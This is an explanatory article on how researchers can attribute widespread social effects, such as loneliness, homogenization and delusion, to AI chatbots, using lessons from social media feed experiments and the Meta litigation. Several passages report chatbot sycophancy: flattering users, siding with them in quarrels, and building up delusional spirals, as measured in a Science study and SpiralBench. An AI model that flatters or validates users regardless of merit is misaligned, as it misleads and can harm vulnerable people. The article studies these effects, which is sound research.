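# Attributing widespread social effects to AI chatbots: what the evidence can show and how to get it faster

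## What it means to attribute a widespread effect to chatbots

AI chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that converse in ordinary language on almost any subject. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji and colleagues. The study found that practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up more than three-quarters of use, while relationships and personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages.

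Researchers, journalists and plaintiffs nevertheless suspect that chatbots are changing people on a large scale. Their four recurring suspicions all concern diffuse effects, which are changes that affect many people slightly or a few people unpredictably, so that no single case proves the cause. The examples that follow are invented.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what people write, say or believe across a population. Suppose thousands of applicants to one university ask a chatbot to polish their essays, and the essays end up with the same structure and the same phrases. Each essay may be better than its first draft, even though the essays as a group have become less varied.

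One worry is that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit, could feed delusions. For example, a man who thinks he has found a code in car licence plates might describe it to a chatbot, get praise for his insight, and return every night with more plates. A long exchange like this, in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together, is called a delusional spiral.

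Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it distresses the user or displaces other relationships. For example, a student might tell a chatbot about every bad day and gradually stop phoning her sister. Skill loss means being less able to do something unaided after using a chatbot, or never learning to do it because of the chatbot. A programmer who has let a chatbot fix every error for a year may no longer be able to find errors alone.

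### Cause and counterfactual

To say that a chatbot caused any of this is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let Y₁ be the student's loneliness in December after a term with the chatbot, and Y₀ her loneliness that same December if she had never opened it. The causal effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀. Y₀ is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, or with a different version of it. Nobody can measure Y₀, because she did use the chatbot.

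Researchers therefore use other people for comparison and settle for an average effect, the mean difference an exposure makes across a group. They often express it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome, so that they can compare results from different questionnaires.

People who don't use chatbots are the easiest comparison group to find, but usually a poor one. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that chatbot users with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their reason for using one, though the link was weak. People with few friends are also more likely to be lonely. A survey could therefore find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier even if the chatbots had no effect, because having few friends led to both the use and the loneliness. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the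 supposed cause and the supposed effect.

Another problem is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Following the same people over time helps to establish which came first, but only to a limited extent. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a one-question measure of emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The study therefore offers some evidence for both directions, though on different measures and from analyses that the researchers describe as exploratory. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, also warned in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better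 for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be driving both the chatbot use and the loneliness, a form of confounding that a year of repeated surveys had not ruled out.

Randomization does remove it. The researcher decides at random who gets the chatbot, so the groups initially differ only by chance, including in things nobody measured. This also rules out reverse causation, because people's loneliness at the start cannot have influenced who got the chatbot. The average outcome in the group without the chatbot then estimates the average Y₀, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the average effect. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and researchers can calculate a margin of error for them.

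Random assignment protects the comparison only as long as the groups stay intact. If more people quit one group than the other, or if the researchers exclude participants because of something that happened after assignment, the remaining participants in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Randomization determines who goes into which group, but not what the comparison group should be doing. Claims about chatbots shift between at least three answers to that question.

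One comparison is between how a person fares with a chatbot and how the same person would fare without one, which is what a parent wants to know. Another is between two versions of a chatbot, such as a flattering model and a blunt one. A company needs this comparison before a release. The broadest comparison is between a society in which chatbots are everywhere and a society that has none.

Results for one of these do not carry over to the others. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from mid-2026, Ben Tappin discusses a widely noticed paper in *Science* on sycophancy. Participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise. This is good evidence about how the two versions differ in their effects,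 but it does not establish that people would have behaved better with no chatbot, because they might have taken the quarrel to a spouse or a friend, who may well have sided with them. In one of the experiments, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most friends would be. The paper also reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

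The comparison between societies is harder still, because an experiment that takes the chatbot away from one person leaves everyone else's in place. In Tappin's example, the friend you would have called is now busy with their own chatbot. An ordinary trial does not measure these effects of other people's chatbot use, which are known as spillovers. Homogenization is hard to study for a related reason, since variety can be measured only across a set of applicants' essays.

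### When the comparison changes the sign

Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on the alternative, and that a different alternative can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. In medicine, likewise, the same drug may work better than a placebo but worse than the existing treatment. Tappin holds that no alternative is correct in itself, but that anyone who wants to know what chatbots are doing to individuals and society should aim to compare chatbot use with what people would have been doing otherwise. Tappin does not claim that the point is new, only that it is repeatedly overlooked in headlines and policy.

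One of Tappin's cases is Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment. In a four-week randomized trial, it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders relative to a control group on a waiting list. Some research suggests that being on a waiting list makes people worse, so part of the measured benefit may have come from the control group getting worse. The publicity around the trial invited a comparison with human therapists, but that would have required a group that saw human therapists.

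The loneliness experiments are a numerical example of the same point. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports them, and a 2024 working paper of the same title by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues contains the full figures. In April 2023 the researchers randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, texting a stranger, using YouTube, or sitting alone with their thoughts. Another group talked to a chatbot posing as a human. Participants rated their loneliness before and after, on a scale up to 100. The last column of the table shows the change for the chatbot minus the change for each activity, with a 95% margin calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

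| 15 minutes of | Before | After | Change | Effect of the chatbot against this activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Texting a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.3 (± 6.6) |
| Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 (± 4.7) |
| Sitting with one's thoughts | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 (± 4.8) |

Fifteen minutes with the chatbot looks like a strong remedy for loneliness when compared with being alone, but no better than usual when the comparison is talking to a stranger. Much of the advantage over being alone arises because the people left alone with their thoughts became lonelier. The paper's abstract ranks the chatbot above YouTube, but on these figures that gap could be due to chance.

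There are other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers dropped 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check given after the activity. Tappin says this could bias the results because it breaks up the randomized groups. De Freitas and colleagues reran the analysis with those people included and report that the results held. The groups left after the exclusions were small, between 37 and 58 people in the rows above, and GPT-3 is several generations old.

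In a second experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week, while a control group only answered questions about loneliness. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups, and without the control group that decline would have been attributed to the chatbot. On four of the seven days, people who had just finished a chat were significantly less lonely than the control group was that day. The dropout rate was higher in the chatbot group (23%) than in the control group (14%), but matching the two groups on demographics did not change the findings.

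These findings concern how people feel minutes after a conversation. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested effects over two weeks. In the study, 296 first-semester students either texted daily with a fellow student they did not know, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among those who had the chatbot, the same as for journaling. The chatbot had matched the stranger in the 15-minute experiment, but it did worse over two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after journaling. Even so, the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than journaling did over the two weeks.

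In each of these experiments, the researchers chose what the comparison group would do, so none uses the alternative that Tappin recommends. Zhao and colleagues came closer by blocking access to chatbots and leaving people to do whatever they would do without them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for productivity, and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. About 8% of the participants who described how their social lives had changed said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Measures of emotional state and broader well-being did not change. Participants knew their chatbot was gone and rated their own loneliness, so expectations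 may account for some of the small difference.

Talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness in one set of experiments, while giving up chatbots reduced it in another. These results are compatible because a chat can help more than doing nothing for 15 minutes and still, over weeks, replace conversations that would have helped more.

The choice of comparison also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines on what "otherwise" refers to. The comparison might be with no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person would have read or heard. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

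Tappin's argument has more force for some harms than for others. It matters a lot for loneliness, because someone who isn't talking to a chatbot might be with a close friend or might be alone. It matters less when a chatbot helps talk someone into a delusion, because most other ways of spending that time, such as watching television, would have been safer. An online forum of people who share the delusion might have done as much damage.

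### Small shifts and rare harms

Even with the right comparison, an average can make an effect look trivial when it matters a great deal across a population. It can also hide catastrophic harm to a few people.

Suppose chatbots raise everyone's score on some measure of distress by 0.05 SD, half the size of the loneliness effect that Zhao and colleagues found. On a scale with an SD of 15, like an IQ test's, that is three-quarters of a point, which nobody would notice in themselves. Suppose also that clinicians worry about anyone above a fixed cutoff, which 5% of people exceeded before the shift. If scores follow a normal distribution, that cutoff is 1.645 SD above the old average but 1.595 SD above the new one, so about 5.5% of people now exceed it. Among 1.2 billion users, that increase is more than six million people.

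A trial can miss a rare severe harm, meaning serious damage to a small fraction of users. Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users gravely harms one in 10,000 of them, or 120,000 people, and doesn't affect the rest. In a trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 people, the expected number of cases would be 0.1, and about nine in ten such trials would have none. Researchers would have to give the chatbot to 100,000 people to expect ten cases. Even if each victim's score worsened by 3 SD, which is enormous, the mean across all users would move by only 0.0003 SD, far less than any trial could detect. Researchers could therefore correctly report no average effect, or even an average benefit, from a chatbot that gravely harms 120,000 people.

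Counting the users who suffer breakdowns doesn't show how many the chatbot harmed either, because people have breakdowns without chatbots too. A condition's base rate is its frequency in the population before any effect of the chatbot. If three users in 10,000 would have suffered this particular harm anyway, there would be 360,000 cases without the chatbot and 480,000 with it. Three-quarters of the 480,000 would have suffered the harm anyway, and their individual histories may not distinguish them from the other quarter.

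## What the disputes over social media feeds taught about evidence

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos or products to show each user and in what order, usually by predicting what that user will click on, watch or share. Facebook, Instagram and X build their main feeds this way. Researchers usually compare these feeds with a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

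Critics blame social media feeds for political polarization and for worsening mental health among young people. Researchers have tested these claims in experiments with tens of thousands of people, and they still disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from a few problems of method, most of which also apply to research on chatbots.

### A comparison feed that changed during the experiment

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics and its own researchers jointly run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the resulting papers. For the best known, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the researchers gave a random selection of consenting users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December.

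The new feed changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, uncivil content fell by almost half, and posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed. People also spent much less time on both platforms. But surveys detected no difference between the groups in polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

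Two sister experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial with 23,377 users in which researchers cut like-minded content by about a third and found no detectable change on eight measures of attitudes. In the other, about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months, and researchers detected no effect on their opinions. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Meta has since cited the feed study as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than people assume.

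A year after the experiment was published, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the original paper had not reported 63 emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's algorithmic feed during the experiment. The changes, which Meta meant to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud, altered the feed that the control group was using.

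The public knows little about most of the 63 measures. Jackson, who helped write a leaked congressional memo describing twelve of them, explains that some demoted a post in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords related to voter fraud, until Facebook dropped it on 30 November. Facebook withdrew several more in early December, while the experiment was still running. The control feed therefore probably changed at least twice in three months.

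Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data on news links and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in the period when the emergency changes could have been in effect.

A rough calculation shows how much the second figure could change the first. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length had about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The ordinary algorithm would then still have filtered out about 22% of the untrustworthy content, roughly half the reported amount.

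That calculation wrongly assumes that both teams measured the same thing and that the changes were in force for the whole experiment. It also assumes that the changes left the chronological feed alone, which is uncertain. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for accuracy. The shift in Bagchi's data starts on 3 November, 40 days into a 91-day experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also relied on a before-and-after comparison, so other events that autumn could have contributed to the shift. They say only that the changes may account for a considerable portion of the 40.9%.

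Neither number is evidence that the ordinary algorithm spreads misinformation, or that the participants' attitudes would have changed under it. The random assignment was sound, and the comparison with Facebook's feed that autumn is still valid, but it is uncertain how far the result applies to the feed people had in an ordinary month.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original authors replied that they stood by their conclusions and stressed that their results were relative to the algorithm in use at the time. They had also warned in the paper that a different algorithm might have given different results. That caveat is correct, but the paper's abstract concluded that "social media algorithms" might not be the root cause of rising polarization, and few readers would have taken that to mean one company's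 algorithm during an emergency. The editors of *Science* thought the problem serious enough to publish an editorial alongside the critique.

Nobody seems to have hidden the changes. Michael Wagner, an academic whose job was to observe the project and report on its rigor, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

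Even with a stable control feed, the experiment would have missed some effects. Participants on the chronological feed still had friends on the algorithmic one, who chose what to share from what the algorithm had shown them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the possibility that ranking also changes what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. An experiment that changes the feeds of a small minority leaves those incentives in place for everyone.

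*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to testing an electricity grid by raising demand at a few random substations. The rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If the researchers raise demand at enough substations, the whole grid goes down, including the control substations, so the groups again show no difference. In both cases, a careless reader would conclude that demand has no effect on blackouts.

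The academics had put their plans on record before the experiment, but platforms don't have to do so before they change an algorithm. Chatbot companies also update their models, often without saying much about what has changed. A three-month trial could start with one model and end with another, so researchers need a dated record of every change that reached their participants.

### Why switching off an algorithm can show nothing

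Guess and colleagues had taken an algorithm away from people who already used it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing an algorithm and introducing one. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen one for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished.

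Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right among people who had been using the chronological feed. Conservative policy priorities rose by 0.11 standard deviations (SD), the belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable by 0.08 SD, and pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these.

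| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people newly on the algorithm had views much like those of people who had been on it all along, while the views of people who left it barely changed. A small sample can't explain why leaving had so little effect, because the comparison for turning the algorithm off included 3,759 people and the one for turning it on included only 1,206.

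Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people followed. The algorithm inserts posts from accounts that a user does not follow, and it favored conservative activists. Some users liked what they saw and followed those accounts, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too and remained there after the algorithm was switched off. A browser extension recorded what a subset of participants would have seen on each feed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts ended up 9 percentage points higher for people the researchers had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not been switched.

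In the notation used earlier for loneliness, the full effect of the algorithm on a person's opinion is Y₁ − Y₀. Let Y₂ be that person's opinion some weeks after giving the algorithm up. Then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y₁ − Y₂) + (Y₂ − Y₀).

An "off" test measures only Y₁ − Y₂, the part of the effect that wears off during the test. Any part that persists is in Y₂ − Y₀, and researchers need people who never had the algorithm to measure that. If a feed moved someone five points and four of those points persisted, an "off" test would find an effect of one point.

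Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the same objection with Duolingo, the language-learning app. If researchers told a random half of its long-time users to stop for a week, both halves would speak their new language about equally well at the end, but that wouldn't mean Duolingo teaches nothing. They also use the example of smokers, who become irritable and gain weight when they quit for two weeks, so a short test of quitting could make smoking look beneficial.

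There are reasons to be cautious about the X result. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had opted out of X's default, the algorithmic feed. They were somewhat older, whiter and better educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the data to adjust for these differences, but they acknowledge that people who opt out of a default might also differ in personality and might react differently to the same posts. The study also covered only one platform, under one owner, during one summer.

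The X experiment contradicts the Meta experiments less than it seems to. Like them, it found no detectable effect on partisanship or hostility toward the other party, even when X's algorithm was switched on. Switching it on did change opinions about current news and policy priorities, which people hold less firmly. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers asked different questions.

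The two-week chatbot block by Zhao and colleagues was also an "off" test. It could detect changes that two weeks without a chatbot would undo, such as calling friends less often, but it was poorly suited to detecting a friendship that had lapsed the year before. Testing the effects of starting to use chatbots requires people who have not yet done so, and they are getting harder to find.

### Six weeks without Facebook

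The largest experiment on feeds and mood was also part of the 2020 project. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the experiment compares six weeks off the platform with one week off.

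Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD). Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but this missed the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted these figures and judged the effect small. It argued that people get real benefits from Facebook and Instagram, such as keeping in touch with friends, "at the cost of only a very modest annoyance". That reading fits the researchers' own estimate that leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile of the distribution to about the 52nd.

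Someone worried about social media could quote the same paper. The Facebook effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions in a review of 419 trials, which seems like a lot for simply not opening an app. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD. (The researchers had not planned that particular subgroup in advance, so it deserves more caution than the main result.)

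The critics can also argue that the experiment understates the harm. Phone-tracking data from some participants showed that about three-quarters of the time saved on Facebook, and essentially all of the time saved on Instagram, went to other apps. So the researchers were largely comparing Facebook with TikTok, YouTube and the rest of the phone, while most parents want to know how having a phone compares with not having one. Participants' friends also stayed on the platforms, and the experiment tested the effect of taking the platforms away from adults who might have had their accounts for a decade.

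A defender of the platforms could reply that the participants may not have been typical users. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who did may have been people who were ready for a break. They also rated their own moods knowing that they had quit, so their expectations may have affected the ratings. Quitting Facebook may also help more than usual in the weeks before a presidential election, although politically engaged users did not benefit significantly more than others.

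The experiment shows a small average improvement among adults who were willing to quit, and both camps can accept that. They disagree about how large an effect must be to matter, and neither set a threshold in advance.

The same experiment shows that even a very large trial can be too small to reliably detect an effect that matters. Leaving Facebook lowered reported votes for Trump by an estimated 2.6 points, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues note is about the size of effect that might tip an election. The estimate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple outcomes. Researchers planning a chatbot trial could state in advance the smallest effect that would justify action, then recruit enough people to detect it.

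### Who controls the results

Under the terms of the 2020 project, Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Wagner called the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission", saying that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

Meta had no such agreement with outsiders for another study it ran in 2020, Project Mercury. The study became public in November 2025, in a court filing by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) sets out the allegations. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.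 According to the filing, Meta then ended the project without publishing the findings, and later told Congress that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet about the findings to tobacco companies withholding their cigarette research.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by Legal Reader, he called it a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects". People who have read for years that Facebook makes users miserable may report feeling better after quitting because they expect to. Stone said Meta did not go on to the full study because the pilot had failed to solve this problem.

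This is a reasonable scientific objection, and it applies to any trial in which people know they have given something up. Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having their control group quit for a week too, so that everyone was in a study about quitting. They still found an improvement, though they could not entirely rule out expectation effects. Their finding makes the direction of the alleged Mercury result plausible, but it doesn't show how much of that result was real.

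At the time of the filing, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them, so outsiders could not judge for themselves. They had only the quotations the plaintiffs chose and a company spokesman's statements. If Meta had published the pilot and explained its flaws, other researchers could have tried to fix them five years earlier.

Independent researchers have lost some of the tools they used to check such claims. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Bagchi and colleagues could question the feed experiment only because Meta had shared a dataset of news links. When they published, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022. They hoped that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act would make more data available.

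Researchers can work without a company's help, as the X experiment shows, but their evidence is then weaker. Gauthier and colleagues had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on their assigned feed, and the sample was too small to determine reliably who was most affected.

Many academics have instead worked with the companies or taken their money. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, collaborated with their employees, or worked for them. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers contained enough information for a reader to identify a tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie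 that the researchers considered disclosable.

A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Academic editors who also had ties handled about a third of the papers for which the researchers could identify an academic editor, and none of those papers disclosed the editor's tie.

A tie can be as slight as having co-written a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, and it doesn't show that anyone bent a result. But papers with ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves shape what spreads. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether funding caused this pattern, since companies may support people who were already interested in users' behavior. Either way, a field could consist entirely of honest papers and still produce little evidence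 about the product. For chatbots, it would help to know which studies companies had started, as well as which ones they had published.

### Teenagers, and a settlement before an answer

The fiercest dispute has been over how social media affects teenagers' mental health. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, scores on a standard questionnaire of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, as smartphones and social media became almost universal. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt attribute much of the decline in young people's mental health to social media. Others, such as Candice Odgers, think the evidence is far too weak to support this claim.

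Most of that evidence is correlational. One review covered 226 studies of correlations between social media use and well-being, all subject to confounding and reverse causation. Allcott and colleagues applied the standard non-experimental methods to the participants in their own experiment and compared the results with the experimental ones. The errors went in unpredictable directions, so there is no simple correction, and we can't treat the correlations as an upper limit on harm by assuming that unhappy people use social media more.

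A more basic limitation of the experiments is that Allcott and colleagues recruited only adults, so the largest trial of its kind includes nobody from the age group the argument is mainly about. They cite a natural experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. This study tested the effect of introducing Facebook rather than removing it, and because whole colleges got access together, it captured some of the effects of other people using it too. But its subjects were college students, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

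Lawyers and legislators acted without waiting for better studies. After newspapers reported on Meta's internal research in 2021, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation, and 29 states sued in 2023. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Meta agreed to settle with 47 states on 26 August, in the trial's second week (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The company will put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more strictly and limit features such as "like" counts.

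Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). The guaranteed part comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's revenue in 2025. The deal still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states doesn't measure the damage that Instagram did to teenagers. AP's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports that the states had been seeking around $200 billion. A company facing a claim of that size would save money on average by settling for $17 billion if it thought its chance of losing in full was above 8.5%. It might also settle to keep its chief executive off the witness stand, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

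The states' claims also differed from the scientific question. They accused Meta of designing features to addict children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta could have misled the public and collected the data even if Instagram had no average effect on teenagers' mental health, and Instagram could have harmed many teenagers without Meta deceiving anyone. The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide any of these claims, so it doesn't clear Meta either.

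None of this makes the settlement a mistake. Governments often have to act before researchers agree, which is the premise of a proposal to let them act on "minimum viable evidence". But how a remedy is introduced affects what researchers can learn from it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises the changes "within months". If Meta introduces the time caps, the quieter notifications and the limits on "like" counts for all children at once, and their mental health then improves, researchers will struggle to tell which change helped, or whether any did. Introducing the changes at different times in randomly chosen states would give much better evidence.

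## How chatbots differ from feeds, and how their effects could build up

Chatbots and feeds both record what a person does, adapt what they present, and record the reaction. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, suggest that this feedback loop may be tighter in a chatbot. A feed selects from posts that already exist, and the platform learns about the user mostly from clicks, follows and pauses. A chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may have just explained what she is afraid of. If the chatbot has a memory, it can also use that explanation when it advises her on a different subject the next week. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have no measurements showing that chatbots influence people more than feeds do.

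Some of these differences make chatbots easier to study than feeds, and others make them harder.

### What is easier to measure, and what is harder

Consent is easier to get for research on chatbots than for research on feeds. One person's Facebook data includes other people's posts and comments, and researchers can't ask a whole network for permission. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, argues that a chat involves only its user, who can export the log and donate it. Experiments are also easier, because a participant can start using a research chatbot alone, while a social network built for research needs the participants' friends to join. Masiello co-founded a firm that advises several AI companies with consumer chatbots on policy. The claim that a chat involves only its user goes too far, because someone who asks for advice about a quarrel will usually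 describe the other person. But the research can go ahead without that person taking part.

Chat logs give researchers another advantage, because they record both what the chatbot said and how the user responded, in order. To study a feed, researchers need records of what the platform showed and what the person did next, and Gauthier and colleagues needed a browser extension to reconstruct what X had shown. A chat log doesn't include what users privately believed or what other people said to them about the subject.

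Reverse causation is also hard to rule out when researchers treat the log as a record of exposure, because what the chatbot writes depends partly on what the user has just written.

Chatbots have no equivalent of the chronological feed, which the X and Meta experiments used as a baseline. That feed follows a simple rule, though it isn't perfectly neutral. Every chatbot reply comes from a model that a company has trained to answer in a particular way, and a version prompted to be blunt is a different product with its own effects.

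If a company updates its chatbot during a study, the chatbot's behavior can change a lot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a user, for instance one exploring a conspiracy theory, and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more. (GPT-5 graded the conversations, including those with ChatGPT-5, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution.) Li and colleagues point out that a company can also change a chatbot's behavior without changing the model, through its memory settings or its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Studies therefore need to record more than the model's name.

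Finally, comparison groups can become less reliable as fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who engaged with companion chatbots with several control groups, including 10,055 users counted as not having engaged with AI assistants or chatbots. Reddit posts don't show everything people do in other apps, so some of these 10,055 may well have been using ChatGPT. If chatbots raise loneliness by 0.10 SD and 70% of a study's supposed non-users are really users, average loneliness in the comparison group would already be 0.07 SD higher, and the measured effect would be only 0.03 SD.

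The genuine abstainers who remain are increasingly people who have decided against chatbots or can't get access to them, which makes confounding worse.

### When other people's chatbots affect you

Even a perfectly run trial can miss spillovers. Suppose that using a chatbot shifts a person's writing by 0.10 SD toward a common style, and that reading what other people now write shifts everyone, users and non-users alike, by a further 0.04 SD. Users then move by 0.14 SD and non-users by 0.04 SD, so comparing the two groups gives 0.10 SD and misses the 0.04 SD shift they share. Random assignment doesn't help, because the control group reads the same emails and websites as everyone else.

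If four in five people use chatbots, the population average shifts by 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.12 SD. If everyone uses them, it shifts by 0.14 SD, and no non-users remain for comparison.

On public platforms, some users may be bots, and researchers may not know whose reactions to count. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) tests a statistical method for this situation, so far on a simulated dating forum where half of the 200 users are bots.

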